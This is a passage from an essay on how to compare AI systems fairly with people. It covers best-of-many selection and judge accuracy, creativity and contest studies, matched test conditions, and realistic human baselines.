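Somebody still has to find the best answer. Suppose a judge scores all the answers and picks the one with the highest score. If r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true quality, the expected quality of the chosen answer is

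chosen = m + r · s · e(n)

provided both sets of scores follow bell curves. A perfect judge has an r of 1. With an r of 0.4, the chosen answer from 100 in the varied group would score 60 instead of 75, no better than a perfect judge would get from the uniform group. With an r of 0, the extra answers are useless and the expected score is 50. Reviewers' opinions of research proposals mostly correlated only weakly with their opinions of the finished projects, so a low r is realistic for some kinds of work. For a mathematical proof in Lean, the checker comes close to a perfect judge.

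Judging also costs time. A person who spent one minute on each of 10,000 ideas would need 167 hours, or about four working weeks.

### Unequal attempts and unequal costs

In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 4,541 ideas from teams of AI models with 341 ideas from human teams. The ideas addressed six problems, including plastic waste and high staff turnover. Five people rated each idea's novelty and usefulness without knowing its source, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings to get a creativity score.

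| Creativity score | AI teams | Human teams |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Score needed to reach the group's top 5% | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Best single idea | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The last row is unfair to the human teams, because the AI teams had 13 times as many chances to produce an outstanding idea. The reported figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.1. If scores follow a bell curve, the extra ideas would add about 0.07 to the best AI score, or about a quarter of the 0.29 gap. The middle row is a better comparison, because the score needed to reach the top 5% doesn't normally rise just because a group has more ideas. AI leads there too, so its advantage doesn't come only from the number of attempts.

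The same study found that AI teams did better than single models, but this comparison is more doubtful because it set each model's single-agent score against the score of its best team arrangement. The best of several arrangements will look good partly by luck, just as the best of several ideas does.

Unequal attempts also complicated AI's results at the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that AI's measured ability can vary by several orders of magnitude depending on the resources and help it gets and on how people report the results. Contestants work alone with only pen and paper, for four and a half hours on each of two days, while models often write several solutions and submit the one they rate highest. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* likens this to several students working separately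 and handing in only the best solution. If each of six students had a 30% chance of solving a problem, there would be an 88% chance that at least one succeeded, though they would still have to recognise the right solution.

At a university programming contest two months later, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, according to a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. The system's first answer was correct on 11 problems, and it needed nine submissions for the hardest, so it would have scored 11 on first answers alone. The extra submissions do not make the result unfair, because contest rules let human teams resubmit too. Their scores on first answers alone might also have been lower.

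People and models could also be compared at equal cost. Terwiesch and colleagues cite estimates that an idea costs a company tens to hundreds of dollars, including meetings and travel, while an extra idea from a model costs almost nothing. At $50 each, $1,000 would buy 20 ideas from people. If these came from the varied group, the best would score about 69, still ahead of the 65 from 10,000 nearly free ideas in the uniform group. If the uniform group's average were 55 instead of 50, its best would score about 70 and win, so a few points in the average can matter more than thousands of extra attempts.

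### What makes a comparison fair

Firestone argues that people and machines should face similar constraints before anyone draws conclusions about how their minds differ. One of his examples is older image-recognition systems that labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects. These systems had to choose from a fixed list of labels. A system might confidently call an arrangement of grey bars a crossword puzzle, which seems bizarre to a person, but it had no way to answer "grey bars". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, the people agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

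Agreement above chance shows that the strange label was weak evidence of a deep difference, but not that people and the machine process images in the same way. Matched conditions can also confirm a difference. In another of Firestone's examples, people and image-recognition networks had the same two possible answers when judging whether two shapes were the same. People found the task trivial, but the networks had great trouble with it.

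Firestone himself recognises that identical conditions are not always fair. Psychologists who study how different species learn from rewards give water to rats and money to human adults, because money would not reward a rat. Likewise, a model and a person may need different instructions for the same task.

Millière and Rathkopf describe a case where unequal preparation changed the result. In "The keys that the man beside the cabinets holds are rusty", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", although two other nouns come between them. An early study found that people handled difficult sentences of this kind better than language models, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more complex than the ones the people had attempted.

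The dispute over altered alphabets raises the same problem. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that those puzzles require counting positions in an unfamiliar sequence, which language models of the time did badly without a programming tool. If so, a low score could reflect poor counting instead of poor reasoning by analogy. People must also track positions, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page.

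Millière and Rathkopf also object to dismissing a model's method because it differs from a person's. They argue that a model can add if it uses a general procedure, even an unusual one, but not if it has only memorised a table of sums. By this standard, the unintended rules in Beger and colleagues' grid puzzles are faulty only if they fail on new cases, as the second-smallest rule does.

One reply is that human thought has to be the standard because it is the only undisputed example of thinking with language. Millière and Rathkopf accept human thought as a starting point, but they do not think a system has to work like a person to have an ability. They disagree with Firestone less than this suggests, because they ask whether a machine has an ability at all, while Firestone asks whether machines resemble human minds. A machine's use of a different method is important evidence on Firestone's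 question.

The human baseline in a comparison can also be unrealistic. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against judging machines by an inflated idea of what people can do. A model that scored 80% on V* would seem to have failed badly against the published human score of 99%, but it would be well ahead of people who see the images at a fixed size on an ordinary screen.

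Someone who only wants to use a system may not care about any of this. Burnell and colleagues' framework judges what a system accomplishes, not how it does so, and treats built-in tools as part of the system. That is reasonable for a company choosing between product ideas. Whether the winning idea took one attempt or 10,000 matters to the company only because of the cost of generating and sorting the ideas.

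The skin-cancer classifier in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* relied partly on rulers as a sign of cancer, so it might raise many false alarms in a clinic that photographed every growth with a ruler. Testing it on that clinic's own photographs would show this problem even if the user didn't know about the rulers. Burnell and colleagues also say that general tests cannot replace trials of a system on the work it will do.
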